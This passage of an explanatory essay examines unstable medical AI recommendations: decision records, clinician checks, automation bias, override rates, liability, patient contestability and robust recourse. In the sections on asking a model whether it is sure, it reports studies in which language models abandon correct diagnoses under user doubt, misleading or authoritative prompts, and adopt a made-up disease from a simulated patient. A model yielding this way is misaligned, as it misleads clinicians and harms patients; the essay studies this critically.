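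The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. A new rule published in October removes the source attributes and the related duties to manage risk, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep them, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. ONC removed them partly because developers said most clinical users did not engage with the information. That is a weak reason, because people are most likely to need such details after something has gone wrong. Hospitals can still demand these details by contract.

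After the change, a patient or her doctor can no longer use the source attributes to check whether the developer trained the tool on people like her. But the attributes never showed which inputs the tool used for her or what score it returned, so even the old rule did not provide a decision record.

### Objections to keeping full records

Privacy is the most serious objection, because a decision record combines a patient's health data with details of how a clinician behaved, and a leak could harm both. Noori and colleagues recommend access controls and suggest pooling de-identified records across hospitals. De-identified records can show that a model performs badly for older patients, but no one can use them to examine a particular patient's complaint. The hospital must therefore also keep an identifiable version, with strict limits on who can open it. Keeping MedLog separate from the legal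 medical record can also limit exposure, but a patient who requests her medical record might not receive the log.

Basic records need little storage, even in large numbers. BEACON generated 223,840 records for 212 patients, more than 1,000 per patient, and a model that predicts missed appointments in New York generated 2.9 million in eight months. At an assumed 2 kilobytes per record, the New York log would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Scans and long traces of a model's intermediate steps need far more space. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping detailed traces for only a sample of cases once a system is established. Sampling works well for audits but badly for complaints, because a hospital that keeps one trace in 20 will have no trace for about 19 in 20 of the patients who complain.

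Software can fill in most of the record without taking up clinicians' time, but it can't supply their reasons. In the Vietnamese trial, which had only 15 patients, clinicians added comments to 1,105 of 3,406 records, about a third. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason after any high-stakes recommendation, whether or not the clinician followed it. If a hospital asked for reasons only when a clinician overrode the model, agreeing would be quicker, and the record would contain the least information about cases in which a clinician followed bad advice.

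Suppliers may also object that a record would expose trade secrets, which Moreira and colleagues list among the limits on contestability. This objection has some force for a supplier's standing instructions, but little for one patient's inputs and score, which reveal almost nothing about a model's parameters. The supplier could keep the secret parts and give the hospital a hash of them on the day of the recommendation. If a dispute arose, an independent examiner could read them in confidence and use the hash to check that the supplier had not changed them.

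## How clinicians test and reject a recommendation

A clinician who doubts a recommendation can test it before deciding whether to follow it. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, call for checks that do not depend on how fluent or confident the software's output is. They derived their framework from 21 published sources and did not try it out in a clinic. With additions to deal with instability, the checks fit into this order:

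1. Check the inputs and the intended use. The record may contain an old weight or another patient's blood result, and a tool developed for adults may not suit a child of 14. Look also for anything important that the software never received, such as the findings of a physical examination.
2. Repeat any doubtful measurement that could change the recommendation.
3. Compare the raw score with the decision threshold, after finding out what the score means. A score of 0.82 is an 82% probability only if the developer has defined the outcome and the period, and has shown that predicted risks match observed frequencies.
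4. In a copy of the case, change a detail that should not matter, such as a spelling mistake, and see whether the recommendation changes.
5. Consult an independent source, such as another test, a different method or a colleague who has not seen the software's output.
6. Decide what to do, taking into account what the patient wants.
7. Record the decision and the reason for it, even if the decision is to follow the recommendation.

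Few cases need every step. For the man with an estimated risk of 9.8%, correcting the outdated smoking entry could resolve the case at the first step. For the patient with the swollen calf, the best independent source is an ultrasound scan, which can find a clot. If a patient may be having a stroke, the usual emergency care comes before the checks.

Changing an irrelevant detail is a useful test mainly with language models. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) reports that two models were fully consistent across 52 scenarios and clinically equivalent versions of them, but cautions that this consistency does not show that the diagnoses were correct. If the recommendation does change, the clinician must run both versions several times to distinguish the effect of the detail from run-to-run variation.

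### Running the model until it agrees

Suppose a doctor wants to refer a patient, but the language model returns "do not refer". Each run has a 0.3 probability of returning "refer", independently of the others. In five runs, the doctor has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one "refer". A doctor who wanted the opposite answer would have about a 99.8% chance of getting at least one "do not refer". Either doctor could then copy the preferred reply into the record.

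A recommendation that a doctor gets by rerunning the model until it agrees proves nothing, because the doctor could probably have obtained it for any patient. Suppose the model outputs "refer" in 60% of runs for patients who need a referral and in 30% of runs for patients who don't. A single run is somewhat informative, since "refer" is twice as common for patients who need a referral. But five runs produce at least one "refer" for 99% of the patients who need a referral and 83% of those who don't, so it is only 1.2 times as common. A doctor who keeps rerunning the model until it outputs "refer" will eventually succeed with every patient, so the answer carries no information about whether the patient needs a referral.

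Repeated runs are useful if the doctor decides beforehand how many to do and counts every answer. In this example, a majority of the five runs would recommend referral for 68% of the patients who need one and only 16% of those who don't. A majority shows only what the model usually answers, and all five runs may make the same mistake if the prompt omits an important symptom.

The same rule applies to measurements. A nurse who keeps retaking blood pressure until the risk falls below 10% has chosen the result. Deciding in advance to average two readings avoids this.

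### Asking the model whether it is sure

A good colleague who is asked "Are you sure?" rechecks the evidence. In *Too agreeable to be accurate?*, Samsel, Dharma and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same question. According to Di Palma and colleagues, ten models diagnosed patients from written vignettes and were then asked the question without any new clinical information. Overall accuracy fell because more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

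A model's accuracy can fall when it changes its answers, even if it is more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, then changes 15% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It loses 12 correct diagnoses and gains at most six, so its accuracy falls to 74% or lower. A doctor who sees one changed answer can't tell whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one.

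Some models do not change their answers when questioned. *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills* describes a test with 40 questions on subjects such as medical ethics and patient safety. When asked "Are you sure?", OpenAI's o1 and three other models never changed an answer, so they also kept all their mistakes. o1's predecessor, o1-preview, changed 12 of its answers, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 78%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

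A question that suggests a wrong answer can make a model less accurate. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, five models gave 200 diagnoses each in response to a neutral prompt, a misleading one, and one that was misleading and also claimed authority. Across the three prompts, Gemini's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 53.0% to 32.5%, and Grok's from 58.5% to 50.5% to 39.5%. A dentist who includes a suspected diagnosis with the case is therefore not getting an independent opinion.

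Patients can also influence a model's output. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models diagnose a simulated patient who held mistaken beliefs. In one example, after one turn of conversation, a model replaced a correct diagnosis with "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up. When a patient brings a chatbot's advice to an appointment, Di Palma and colleagues suggest asking about the prompt and the complete answer. A doctor who reads only the last reply can't tell whether the patient influenced it.

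*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) proposes a score that separates a model's yielding to the user from random instability. The score can help researchers compare models over many questions, but it can't show why a model changed a single answer at the bedside.

Asking the model how confident it is works somewhat better. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested a medical model on 45 invented vignettes. The model was right in 93.5% of trials, and its average stated confidence was 78.4%. It stated higher confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time. But its errors clustered in cases with conflicting evidence, where its stated confidence was too high and a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion.

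### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest measurement of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

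When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones. These figures may not carry over to a working clinic, where radiologists might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. They might also check a product less carefully if it was almost always right.

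A simulated study of 223 health professionals found that wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which summarises the study, also reports that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten". A probability cannot rise tenfold if it starts above 10%, so if the professionals were right more often than that without advice, the figure probably refers to odds. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

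Physicians trained in AI can still diagnose less accurately when a language model gives them wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. One group saw correct advice from a language model on six cases, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Because only three cases had faulty advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap of 11.6 points.

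Explanations of a model's output have helped clinicians less than advocates hoped. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the advice came with pictures of the regions that had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that an explanation added to an opaque model only approximates how the model reached its output and may mislead.

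More reasoning from the model may not make up for a biased suggestion. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggested diagnoses improved the work of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced this benefit, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

Clinicians also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Telling clinicians to distrust software would therefore make them less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to disregard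 good advice.

The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw only one suggestion for each image, so their results do not show what clinicians do when the same software recommends treatment and then advises against it five minutes later.

### What override rates can reveal

Hospitals can count overrides easily, and Di Palma and colleagues recommend monitoring them. Most of the older evidence concerns drug safety alerts, which warn of allergies or dangerous combinations. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians overrode about 53% of alerts. Reviewers judged only about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate.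 Most such alerts came from fixed rules, so the figures are a poor guide to how often clinicians override newer models.

An override rate does not show whether clinicians rejected the recommendations that were wrong. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and clinicians override 100. If they override the 100 wrong ones, every patient gets the right care. If they override 100 correct ones and follow all the wrong ones, 200 patients get the wrong care. The override rate is 10% in both cases. To tell them apart, reviewers must examine a sample of accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones.

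A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody has time to question it. Instability makes the rate harder to interpret. If a model recommends referral in 30% of runs for a certain kind of patient, a doctor who never refers such patients will override it 30% of the time, and all the variation will come from the model.

### When the clinician and the model disagree

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, compare a conflict between doctor and model to a disagreement between equally competent experts. Philosophers disagree about whether each expert should then become less confident or may keep their original view. Human experts can exchange reasons, but a doctor can't do this with an opaque model and so has little basis for deciding whose judgement is better. Grote and Berens worry that doctors will defer to the model to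 protect themselves.

Comparing a clinician's judgment with a model's recommendation works only if the model recommends the same thing each time. The nurse who booked an appointment for the patient with the swollen calf disagreed with the reply on her screen, but four of the ten further runs supported her decision. Such an even split gives her little reason to change her mind. A stable recommendation from a well-tested model would give her more reason, provided that the model's inputs were correct.

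Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a rule in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. The doctor in charge forms an opinion and the model supplies a second one. If the two opinions agree, the doctor goes ahead. If they disagree, another human expert gives an opinion. People remain responsible for the decision, and the hospital saves its specialists' time for disputed cases.

This rule is sensible for a model that always gives the same answer, but when the answer varies between runs, the rule's result depends partly on chance. The model described earlier recommends referral in 60% of runs for patients who need one and 30% for those who don't. If a doctor decides against referring a patient who needs it, the model's output will match that mistake 40% of the time, and then nobody else will look at the case. If the doctor reruns the model until it gives a match, one will appear within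 five runs 92% of the time.

A hospital could repair the rule by setting the number of runs at five and calling in a second doctor if at least two return "refer". That would catch 91% of the first doctor's mistakes instead of 60%. It would also call in a second doctor for 47% of the patients who don't need a referral, up from 30%. Whether this is worth the specialists' time depends on how dangerous a missed referral is. For a risk score, the hospital could use rebuilt models in the same way. The man with a score of 9.8% might qualify for a second opinion because 84 of 200 rebuilt models put him at or above the threshold.

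The second doctor should form an opinion before seeing the model's output, or automation bias may affect both doctors. The two may still disagree without either being at fault. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 people, including pathologists, software developers and patient representatives. The pathologists distinguished a discrepancy, which is a difference of professional opinion, from an error, which is a failure to meet the expected standard. When a model gives contradictory outputs for identical input, neither term fits well, since no one's professional opinion changed between the two runs.

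### Liability for following and for rejecting advice

The pathologists assumed that they would be liable only for errors, but Redrup Hill and colleagues note that courts might treat some discrepancies as errors. Liability for malpractice usually depends on whether a clinician fell below the accepted standard of care, and Giorgetti and colleagues explain that courts generally rely on expert witnesses to decide this. Under this test, a doctor is not automatically negligent for following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice, but must have acted reasonably on the information available at the time.

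Experiments with members of the public suggest that rejecting advice is often the riskier choice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. The software recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting a recommendation of the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the software recommended an unusual dose, a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard one gained no similar protection.

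Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient if AI software had detected it, compared with 50.0% if the software had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. Fewer sided with the patient when also told how often the software raised false alarms.

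Participants in both experiments read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury would, and in many countries judges decide these cases. Both experiments also described only patients who had been harmed. A doctor who rightly overrides bad advice rarely ends up in court, so the results do not measure the overall risk of overriding, but they give a cautious doctor a reason to follow advice that seems wrong.

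In a lawsuit, unstable output could help either side. If a patient's clot went untreated, her lawyer might show that the model recommended a same-day visit in four of ten runs. A doctor accused of ignoring a warning might show that it appeared in only two of ten runs. Neither side could make its argument if the hospital stored only one output.

### What an override requires from the hospital

Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys fast, accurate software, makes its physicians "controllers" of the output, and gives them more patients because reviewing takes less time than a full assessment. The physicians soon approve almost everything. When a patient comes to harm, they may bear more of the blame than their control over the decision justifies, which partly shields the manufacturer and the hospital that designed the work. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge"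 for a physician in this position.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Giorgetti and colleagues observe that Article 14 gives little detail on how to make it effective. Di Palma and colleagues call oversight superficial when the clinician lacks training, time, information about the system or the authority to challenge it. A hospital can compare its own arrangements with this list. For example, if it allows two minutes for each of 60 outputs but a proper check takes eight, a doctor can check at most 15 and must approve the other 45 unread. The hospital has to allow more time or decide which outputs need a full check.

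Clinicians need to see the inputs, the raw score and the threshold, because they cannot test a "do not refer" recommendation without them. They also need permission to order a scan or book an appointment despite the recommendation, without first persuading a manager that the software is wrong. A target for how often doctors agree with the software would undermine that permission, because a doctor might meet it by approving recommendations that deserve a challenge.

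Finally, the hospital must name someone who has to respond when a clinician reports a bad recommendation. In the case of the swollen calf, that person would find out why the software retrieved only a leaflet on muscle strain.

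## What patients need to know to challenge a recommendation

A patient who doubts a recommendation usually can't see the raw score or rerun the software, and she may not know that her doctor used any. How much the hospital should tell her depends on why she needs the information.

### Explanation as a means of contesting

Laws and guidelines often call for medical AI to be explainable without saying what counts as an explanation. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, describe two extremes. A hospital might have to show why a diagnosis is scientifically the best account of the patient's signs and symptoms, or it might only have to say that a machine reached the diagnosis from health data. Few doctors could meet the first requirement, and the second gives the patient no basis for a challenge.

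Ploug and Holm propose that an explanation is adequate if the patient can use it to contest the diagnosis. They regard a bare right to say "I disagree" as empty. What patients need is effective contestability, which includes a right to the information that a challenge requires. To find out what that is, they ask what a patient might want to dispute and which of her interests are at stake. They arrive at four dimensions:

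- the use of her data, which can invade her privacy or harm her if the data are wrong or out of date
- bias, which can lead to discrimination
- performance, because a wrong diagnosis can harm her
- the division of labour between software and staff, because the quality of the diagnosis may suffer if staff rely on the software too much.

Each dimension has items of information, thirteen in all. The table applies them to the 61-year-old man from the invented clinic, whose estimated risk of 9.8% was just below the 10% threshold for a drug. The answers about training and testing are also invented.

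| Dimension | Item | Answer for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Types of data | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking |
| Data | Sources | Clinic register, nurse's reading that day, laboratory test from February, questionnaire from 2019 |
| Bias | Training data | Records of 12,000 patients, 2005–2015 |
| Bias | Who labelled the data | Hospital doctors, when they coded diagnoses |
| Bias | Tests for bias | By age and sex, but not by ethnicity |
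| Performance | Level of performance | AUC of 0.76, good calibration overall |
| Performance | How the developer tested it | On 5,000 patients from other clinics |
| Performance | Key inputs | Age and blood pressure |
| Performance | Alternatives | Start the drug now |
| Performance | What would reopen the decision | An estimated risk of 10% or more |
| Division of labour | Role of the software | Estimated the risk and proposed no drug |
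| Division of labour | Role of staff | The doctor read the result and decided |
| Division of labour | Who is responsible | The doctor |

The most useful answer for this man is the date of the questionnaire, because it may lead him to correct the smoking entry, whereas he can't use the AUC to correct anything. Ploug and Holm concede that it makes little sense to contest a diagnosis only because the system might perform poorly, since this doesn't identify anything the doctor should have considered. So they also ask for the key inputs, the alternatives and the conditions for reopening the decision. The item on alternatives suits a diagnosis better than a risk score, because it assumes several possible diagnoses, each with its own probability.

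Ploug and Holm would require hospitals to tell every patient when a clinician has used advice from an AI system, but to supply the rest of the list only if a patient contests that advice. Hospitals would also have to train staff to help patients judge whether they have grounds to contest it. This keeps the burden low, but it relies on patients to suspect that something is wrong. The man has no reason to ask about a form he filled in seven years ago. It would be safer to show every patient the data and their dates without waiting for a request.

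### Less than full explainability

Simulatability, a strict standard of explainability, requires that a person be able to work through every step of a model's calculation in a reasonable time. A risk equation meets this standard but a deep neural network does not, so enforcing it would rule out some of the most accurate models. Ploug and Holm claim that contestability requires less and never reduces accuracy. A hospital can describe the training data, the tests and the division of responsibility without knowing how a network combines its inputs, though it must spend resources on collecting this information and training staff.

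A hospital that uses a deep network may be unable to tell patients reliably which inputs were key to a recommendation, because an explanation added afterwards may not match how the model actually works. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of malignancy, along with a heat map of the regions that influenced the result. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist can point to a place on the scan but can't say what the software detected there.

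Contestability also requires more than simulatability. Anyone with a calculator can reproduce the man's 9.8% without learning that his smoking entry is seven years old.

Ploug and Holm also deny holding machines to a double standard. Doctors can be biased or mistaken, and nobody can fully reconstruct a doctor's reasoning, so patients should be able to contest human diagnoses too. They would need different information to do so, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data, but Ploug and Holm leave it to others to specify what that information is. Until someone does, software faces stricter demands in practice, since a patient can seldom find out how often her own doctor's diagnoses are correct. The difference is partly justified because a developer can test a model on thousands of stored cases, and one faulty model can affect patients at many hospitals.

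### Testing one patient's case for bias

If the general information suggests a relevant bias, Ploug and Holm would give the patient a right to have her own case investigated. One method is to modify her data and see whether the system still gives the same result. The same method can test for input instability, because both tests change something that should not affect the result. A test for bias changes a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, while a test for instability might add a space to the text or use a second photograph.

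Rerunning a language model once can mislead. Suppose a woman with chest tightness suspects that a model takes women's symptoms less seriously. The hospital changes "woman" to "man" in a copy of her message and runs each version once. If the model recommends a visit in 70% of runs for both sexes, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If it recommends a visit in 90% of runs for men and 60% for women, they will also differ 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). The hospital has to run both versions many times to tell these cases apart. It should do the same with a meaningless change, such as an extra space, to check whether changing the sex has a larger effect.

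For an image classifier or risk equation, running the original and altered inputs once each is enough to show whether the altered detail affects the result. The model may still be biased even if the result doesn't change, because other inputs may be closely related to the patient's sex or ethnicity.

Ploug and Holm also suggest comparing the system with earlier or alternative systems, which is similar to comparing rebuilt models. They offer both methods as ways to detect bias. Running these tests takes the same work when a patient suspects instability, so there is little reason to reserve them for claims of discrimination.

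### What instability adds to the list

The thirteen items treat a recommendation as one output from a model whose performance is known. The evidence on instability seems to imply that patients need three more, though Ploug and Holm don't propose this.

Patients need to know how far their risk estimate is from the decision threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a doctor could truthfully tell a patient that he was "below the threshold" whether his risk was 2% or 9.8%, but repeating a blood-pressure reading would be worthwhile only at 9.8%.

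Patients also need to know the range of results over repeated runs or, for a fixed equation, over rebuilt models. Without that range, the distance between a result and the threshold can mislead them. The man should also learn that 84 of the 200 rebuilt models would have recommended the drug.

The patient also needs to know which version of the model produced her recommendation. For systems that keep changing after release, Ploug and Holm argue that it is enough to give patients evidence from when the hospital introduced the system and from its latest test. But without knowing the version, a patient can't tell whether that evidence applies to her recommendation.

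Many patients would struggle to use a sheet with sixteen entries. Ankolekar cites estimates that 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and warns that too much technical detail can lead patients to defer to the doctor. She suggests telling them the system's recommendation, its level of confidence and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. Hospitals could then check whether patients can answer questions on these points after the appointment. For the man, two sentences might be enough: "Your risk came out just under the level at which we recommend the drug. About four in ten other versions of the calculation, built in the same way, would have led us to recommend it."

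### What patients say they want

*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups held with 87 patients between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants were generally enthusiastic about medical AI, but they wanted to be able to opt out of it, dispute its recommendations and correct its mistakes. They were uncomfortable relying on a recommendation if they could not evaluate the reasons for it themselves. Some had found errors in their medical records, including one person whose chart listed procedures that never took place. Others feared that insurers would pay only for what the software recommended.

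Participants also expected their doctors to protect them from the software's mistakes. The experiments on automation bias suggest this confidence is partly misplaced, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

The sample was unusual in that about 93% of participants were white, 45% had worked in healthcare or health science, and none reported that AI had ever affected their care. They were therefore reacting to imagined uses, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared. The main themes didn't include the possibility that software might give the same patient a different answer on another day. If patients don't think to ask about this, hospitals will have to raise it themselves.

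### Refusal without an alternative

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that patients can meaningfully opt out of AI only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. For example, a hospital might return scan results within two days when software helps to read them, but take six weeks when a patient refuses the software. A woman with a suspected tumour may be formally entitled to refuse, but the delay could harm her more than a mistake by the software would.

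Yu proposes that patients have rights to know what AI does in their care, to choose, to contest, and to have meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement requires a clinician who can understand the decision, intervene, and reverse it if necessary. Yu accepts that these rights can't work the same way everywhere. Explaining the options may delay treatment in an emergency, and an unconscious patient can't choose. A teenager may welcome AI when the parents do not, which raises the question of who decides. Yu would therefore strengthen the safeguards as the software gains authority and its mistakes become more harmful or harder to reverse.

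The article presents an argument but no data, and Yu acknowledges that only evidence can show whether such safeguards protect patients. Keeping a pathway without AI costs money, and that pathway may be less accurate. But it would also help patients who never refuse AI, because a clinician working without the software can give an independent second opinion when a patient contests its output.

### The smallest change that alters the result

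Ploug and Holm's list includes what would lead the hospital to reconsider. A counterfactual explanation can supply this by stating the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with an income of £45,000. They intend such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

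To find the change, a computer searches for altered data x′ that solve

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the desired output. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and altered data. The computer raises λ, the weight on reaching the desired output, until the result is close enough. Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance as

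d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

where MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how much it usually varies between people. If this is 10 mmHg for blood pressure, a change of 2 mmHg counts as 0.2. If it is 0.8 mmol/L for cholesterol, a change of 0.4 mmol/L counts as 0.5, so the search would prefer the change in blood pressure.

Suppose a clinic does not recommend a drug to a man whose systolic pressure reads 138 mmHg. Its equation puts his risk at 9.98% for a reading of 139 and 10.2% for 140, and the clinic could explain that it would have recommended the drug at 140. A loan applicant given this kind of explanation can try to earn more, but the man should not raise his blood pressure to qualify for treatment. He can still use the explanation to contest the recommendation, because it gives him a good reason to ask for a second reading.

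Wachter and colleagues also tried the method on a neural network that predicts diabetes in women of Pima heritage. One woman's explanation was that her score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. The method treats inputs as independent, although a real change in one often affects others. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that the assumption is sensible when someone is looking for mistakes in the data, because one wrong entry need not affect the rest. That argument supports using the explanation to contest a record, but it doesn't justify using it to choose a treatment.

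### Advice that a retrained model no longer honours

To find recourse in computer scientists' narrower sense, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, look for the least costly action a that would change the decision:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The output +1 is the desired decision, and A(x) contains only actions that are possible for this person, which excludes changing their age, for example. If no action in A(x) produces +1, the calculation proves that the model gives the person no recourse. Ustun and colleagues note that this can happen even with a simple, transparent equation, and that a stricter decision threshold can remove recourse that people had before.

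Suppose a hospital offers knee replacements only to patients whose predicted risk of complications is below 5%. A woman 1.65 metres tall has a body mass index (BMI) of 36 and a predicted risk of 6.5%. The hospital turns her down and asks her to lose 8 kg, which would lower her BMI to 33. In its model, each unit of BMI adds 0.1 to the log-odds of complications, so her predicted risk would fall to 4.9%. While she is losing the weight, the hospital retrains the model. The new model gives the same risk at a BMI of 36 but adds only 0.08 per unit. At a BMI of 33 her predicted risk is now 5.2%, and the hospital turns her down again.

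Robust recourse guards against this by requiring the advice to hold under a set of plausible models. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for the altered data x″ that solve

arg min over x″ ∈ A, max over δ ∈ Δ, of ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λc(x, x″)

M_δ is the model after a shift δ, and Δ is the set of shifts considered plausible. The loss ℓ is large when the shifted model refuses the person, c is the cost of the change, and λ now sets the weight on that cost. The program finds the plausible shift under which the current advice performs worst, adjusts the advice to withstand that shift, and repeats until the advice stops changing. If the hospital considered any figure from 0.06 to 0.12 per unit of BMI plausible, and the woman's starting risk stayed the same, it would have to advise a BMI of 31. She would then need to lose about 14 kg instead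 of 8.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the method on loan and school records. With logistic regression and one of their two measures of the effort needed to follow advice, the robust advice remained valid for 67% to 98% of people after the model changed, compared with 29% to 54% for advice from Wachter and colleagues' method. Following the robust advice took about three times as much effort in one dataset and slightly less in another.

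Results on medical data are similar. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compared methods of generating advice on four datasets, including one on diabetes and one on breast cancer. Each piece of advice was tested on 200 altered versions of the network that produced it. On the diabetes data, advice from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid in only 58.6% of cases on average. A robust method called RobX achieved almost 100%, but the changes it recommended were about three times as large.

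The smallest change that would reverse a recommendation is fragile because it puts the patient just past the model's decision threshold, where predictions flip most often. Retraining the networks on resampled patients changed fewer than 5% of their ordinary predictions on average, but it invalidated a far larger share of the advice about what to change.

The robustness of advice also depends on which model changes its designers anticipated. One method in the comparison, APΔS, allows for small shifts in a network's parameters. On the breast cancer data, 94% of its advice still held after such shifts, but only 11% held when the researchers retrained the network from new random starting values. A hospital that promises "robust" advice should say what kinds of retraining it has tested.

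*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires only a chosen share of plausible retrained models to agree, not all of them. If that share is 95%, at least 190 of 200 retrained models would have to accept the woman for the operation. This keeps a few extreme models from increasing the amount of weight she is asked to lose.

Even a model that never changes can turn a patient down after she follows its advice. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) notes that advice should tolerate small differences in how people carry it out, such as reaching a BMI of 33.4 instead of 33. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, add that a person's other circumstances may have changed by the time of the second decision. For example, the patient may have developed a heart condition.

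The hospital could promise to judge her by the old equation for a year. That would be fair if the new equation differed only by chance, but if the retraining revealed a real danger, keeping the promise could expose her to an unsafe operation.

### Changing the prediction without changing the disease

Patients can't change many medical inputs. In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, one counterfactual explanation for a low-risk patient includes an increase in age. Another involves reducing ST-segment depression, a sign on a heart tracing that a patient can't adjust directly. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not restrict their methods to changes that people could make. Their breast cancer data describe cell nuclei, so even perfectly robust advice would require a woman to change how her cells look.

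Developers can limit the search to things clinicians control. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* describes software that lets clinicians choose which inputs may vary, such as medication, and set limits on the dose. The resulting suggestions are feasible, but they may not help the patient. If doctors in the training data gave a drug mostly to healthier patients, the model may predict a better outcome for anyone who takes it, even if the drug does nothing.

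*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the prediction, from improvement, a change in the underlying condition. For example, if a patient takes paracetamol for a fever, a model that relies on temperature may classify them as healthy while they are still infected. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that advice to treat symptoms can also stop working when the model is retrained. If many infected patients lower their temperature this way, a model trained on their records will rely on temperature less. König et al. therefore recommend only actions that improve both the prediction and the underlying condition.

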